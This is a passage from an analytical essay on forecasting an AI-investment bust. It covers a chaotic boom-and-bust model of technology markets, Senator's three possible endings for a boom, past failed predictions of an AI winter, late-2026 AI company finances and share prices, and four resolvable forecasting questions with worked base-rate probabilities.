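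Roman and Bertolotti set *b* at 0.025, *c* and *d* at 0.05, *r* at 0.01 and *u* at 100. The outcome then depends on *α*:

- Below *cd*/(*bu*), which is 0.001, the technology attracts too little investment to take off.
- Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market may overshoot at first but settles down. Unmet demand comes to rest at *cd*/(*αb*), for example at 50 when *α* is 0.002.
- Above about 0.005, booms and busts continue indefinitely without any outside shock.

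In the full model, technologies form a network, and the capacity *u* of each technology's market grows at the rate *u*′ = *σ* max(0, Σ*yₖ* − *y*). Here *y* is demand for the technology, Σ*yₖ* is the combined demand for related technologies, and *σ* is the diffusion rate, or how strongly the technologies influence one another. Capacity grows when demand for the related technologies exceeds demand for the technology itself, and it never shrinks.

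In the equations, both thresholds for *α* are inversely proportional to capacity. An *α* of 0.001 is barely enough for a market of capacity 100 to take off, but once capacity passes about 510, the same value is above the threshold for cycles. A growing market can therefore become unstable in this model even if investors respond to sales as they did before. This calculation is only approximate because it treats capacity as constant during each cycle.

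The simulations behave much like this. With *α* at 0.001, the network settles down when *σ* is 0.001. When *σ* is 0.005, it goes through irregular booms and busts, each generally larger than the last, until demand collapses to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable sooner.

The irregular regime is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice with starting demand that differed by 0.01, and the gap grew roughly as e^(0.001*t*). An error therefore doubles about every 693 time units (ln 2/0.001). A 10% error in measuring today's demand would reach 100% after about 2,300 units, and data ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only another 2,300.

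For comparison, the single-technology equations give a cycle of about 450 units near the threshold. If cycles in the network are about as long, a perfectly calibrated model could date the first few busts but none after that. Not knowing the parameters would be a bigger obstacle to dating the next bust than chaos would.

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters. Roman and Bertolotti chose theirs to illustrate typical behaviour. The model's time unit also has no fixed length, so the 450-unit cycle lasts about nine years if a unit is a week and about 37 years if it is a month. They describe the model as "not predictive in a temporal sense".

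There is little evidence that the model describes real markets. Roman and Bertolotti compare the chaotic runs with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. The graphs look alike, but many models can produce irregular spikes, and they did not fit theirs to part of the data and test it on the rest. Their policy advice is also hard to reconcile with the results. They recommend spreading knowledge more freely between technologies, but spreading it faster leads to chaos in the full model. They argue that open standards can help if the standards also prevent a few technologies from dominating the network, an effect they infer from their comparison of networks.

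Still, the mechanism is plausible, so a forecaster has reason to measure how strongly investment responds to sales and how long that investment takes to produce something customers can buy.

### Three ways a boom can end

A boom need not end in a bust. Senator distinguishes three endings. In *disillusionment*, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, companies close their pilot projects, and research funding disappears. In *realism*, the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes one component of larger systems. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He classes expert systems as disillusionment and the internet as explosion. He hopes for something like realism for LLMs and considers it far more likely than the extremes, but gives no probabilities.

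His comparison of the two booms gives some idea of which ending to expect:

| | Expert systems | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote rules | Training on text from the internet |
| Special hardware | Small numbers of machines, mainly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies |
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |
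| Main weakness | Unreliable outside a narrow subject, costly to maintain | Knowledge may be inaccurate and is hard to inspect |

Several companies in the 1980s sold expert system "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. This was a poor business because most of the cost lay in adding the knowledge, and customers wanted a finished product for their own industry. Senator names four of these companies, none of which survives. An LLM already contains a great deal of knowledge, so its makers are much better placed.

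Expert systems often automated only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because they spend little of it on diagnosis. The same could be true of LLMs. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing in 2025, and a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one purpose. Both findings can be true if companies try many uses and keep a few. The failure rate may have fallen since 2025, because AI agents can now complete tasks lasting many hours.

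Senator also describes a danger that fits none of his three endings. Companies racing one another might deploy AI carelessly and cause a disaster. Strict regulation and public alarm would then cut off funding. A forecaster who watches only for disappointment would miss this kind of bust, because it could come while the technology was improving quickly.

The same boom can have more than one of these endings. The internet transformed the world, but investors who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost most of their money.

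### Winters that did not come

Predictions that the deep learning boom was about to stall go back at least to 2018, when, according to Chauvet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that deep learning was close to hitting a wall. He listed ten problems with the technique, including that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, struggled with open-ended inference and gave answers that nobody could fully explain or trust.

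Several of these criticisms are still correct. Neural networks learn from far more text than any person could read, and researchers can't explain most of what happens inside them. Other criticisms no longer apply. For example, one test of common sense from that period used sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was so big" and asked which object was big. LLMs now answer such questions easily. The field kept growing while some of the ten problems remained unsolved, so even a correct list of a technology's weaknesses is poor evidence that a bust is near.

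In Chauvet's account, Marcus gave no date or probability, so his warning can't be scored. Suppose a reader had inferred from it a 60% chance of a bust by the end of 2023. The formula, based on one past bust in 62 years, gave 14%. Measured by research activity, there was no bust, and the Brier scores are 0.36 for the reader and 0.02 for the formula. If the slump in corporate investment from 2021 to 2023 counts as a bust, the reader scores 0.16 and the formula 0.73.

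Later sceptics often based their doubts on a single disappointing product. Senator remarks that GPT-5's release in 2025 made people more doubtful that larger models would lead to AGI. Those doubts, like the plateau forecast on Redwood Research's blog, came shortly before progress sped up. The cool reception of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 should therefore change a forecast of AI progress only slightly, though it matters a good deal to OpenAI.

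Financial warnings have a similar record. In November 2026, researchers at London Business School and Cambridge University published a language-model analysis of about 486,000 articles from *The Economist*, dating back to 1843. It estimated a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble that September. But the method also implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, more than three times the historical rate of 5.7%.

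### The boom at the end of 2026

AI share prices fell in late 2026 even as AI's abilities improved. On 20 November, the day Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, the company's shares fell 8.5% and those of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 14%. By then Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since 6 October, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

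Share prices also reflect much besides demand for AI. Nvidia had just raised its revenue outlook, but it also faced a scandal over its chief executive and a reported investigation of its accounting. Voters in the midterm elections had backed moratoriums on new data centres. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% on 4 December, and that shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), so investors were worried about AI in particular. Yet Anthropic's shares had recovered to 45% above their initial offering price.

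Spending plans have continued to rise. S&P Global Market Intelligence expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to make $5.8 trillion in capital investments between 2026 and 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese report on its research. S&P's August estimate was $5.3 trillion.

The companies' businesses no longer earn enough to pay for all this. After the autumn's results, analysts raised their forecasts of the five companies' capital spending for 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion, but raised their forecasts of operating cash flow, the cash from ordinary business, by only $102 billion. Forecast spending now exceeds forecast cash flow in each of the three years. S&P Global Ratings, which included SpaceX in its group, estimated in August that cash flow after investment would not recover until 2029, according to 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*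 (2026).

Borrowing fills much of the gap. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in September that the largest cloud companies would invest more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 and take in about $1 trillion. 董 (2026), in *AI“资本局*, gives these other figures from the bank's research:

- The companies' debts and lease obligations had reached $770 billion.
- Their share of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies had risen from 2% in 2025 to 19% in 2026.
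- Google had stopped buying back its own shares, which had cost it more than $60 billion a year, and had issued $50 billion of new ones.
- Together with Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom, the companies had made more than $3.1 trillion in commitments and guarantees that did not yet appear on their balance sheets.

The $200 billion shortfall in 2027 alone would add about a quarter to the $770 billion. When companies invest only what they earn, a fall in share prices need not affect their plans. Once they depend on bond buyers and new shareholders, nervous investors could start a bust by forcing them to cut back, even if customer demand has not fallen.

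AI companies' revenue is growing, but less evenly than before. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, which means it lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its annualised revenue (revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a full year) then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's target.

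Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has had trouble raising $20 billion from investors. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told her that the company had $130 billion available, which would last almost three years at this year's rate. That makes a sudden collapse unlikely, unless OpenAI's losses grow or its commitments fall due faster than it expects.

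Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry. Google and Anthropic were competing strongly for the same customers, so some of OpenAI's missing revenue may have gone to them. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies would be a better guide. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, while the company's own figure for the end of that quarter was $50 billion.

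### Four questions about a bust

"Will the AI boom end by 2028?" can't be resolved, because share prices, funding, research and capability could each give a different answer. It is better to ask about them separately:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Share prices | Will the Nasdaq Composite close below 18,000 on any day before the end of 2027? |
| Funding | Will the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle be at least 25% lower in 2028 than in 2027? |
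| Research | Will the main track of NeurIPS receive fewer valid submissions in 2028 than in 2026? |
| Capability | Will METR's time horizon take more than 12 months to double, measured on models released in 2027? |

The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, so it would have to fall by another 26% to reach 18,000. One can get a simple starting probability by assuming that prices move at random, with no overall trend and a typical movement of 25% a year. The chance of ending 2027 below 18,000 is then about 13%. The chance of touching that level at some point before then is about twice as high, at 25%, because a price that reaches it is equally likely to finish above or below. This second probability falls to 15% if the typical movement is 20% a year, and rises to 34% if it is 30%. The prices of options, which investors buy as insurance against a fall, would show how much movement investors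 expect. Reports on Nvidia's accounts and on interest rates are far more relevant to this forecast than any test of what AI can do.

The history of busts suggests a low starting probability that funding will fall, and companies currently plan to spend more. They would also find it difficult to cut spending quickly, because their commitments include $1.1 trillion in leases that have not begun and $1.7 trillion in promised purchases, though they can renegotiate contracts if they have to. Signs of trouble would include failed bond sales, cancelled data centres and cloud customers who don't renew. Bond buyers already demand about 7.9% a year to lend to Oracle for 30 years.

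The chance that the companies make the 25% cut depends partly on whether the Nasdaq falls below 18,000. Suppose the chance of that fall is 25%, and the chance of the cut is 40% if the fall happens and only 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of the cut is then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 14%. The 40% and 5% are guesses, but writing them down lets two forecasters see where they disagree.

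The question also has to specify the accounting. Microsoft recently extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which moved many leases into a category that it excludes from capital spending. Its reported spending could therefore fall even if it rented as many buildings as before. The question should count both kinds of lease in both years.

The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS looks unlikely to fall within two years, because it rose by 49% in 2026. Research can also flourish when money is short, as it did in 2023. A fall would be more likely if stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas sooner, but the evidence for that is too weak to change the forecast much. Hiring would probably fall before the number of papers does, because a laboratory can stop recruiting in a week, while work already under way produces papers for a year or more. A forecaster could therefore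 count research vacancies at a fixed list of companies and universities every month. A forecasting question about the number of papers should be void if NeurIPS limits how many each author may submit, since a fall would then reflect the rule.

AI capability is very unlikely to fall outright, because a trained model doesn't get worse when money runs out, although its owner may stop offering it. A slowdown is more realistic. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The older trend was seven months, so a doubling time above 12 would be a sharp break. Data centres that companies have already paid for will keep adding computing power through 2027, even if investors lose interest that spring. A slowdown that year would therefore more likely have technical causes, for instance if the recent drop in pretraining loss was a one-off recovery from earlier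 mistakes. The greater risk to a forecasting question about the slowdown is that METR runs out of tasks long enough to test the best models, so the question needs a second measure, named in advance, in case METR stops publishing the first.
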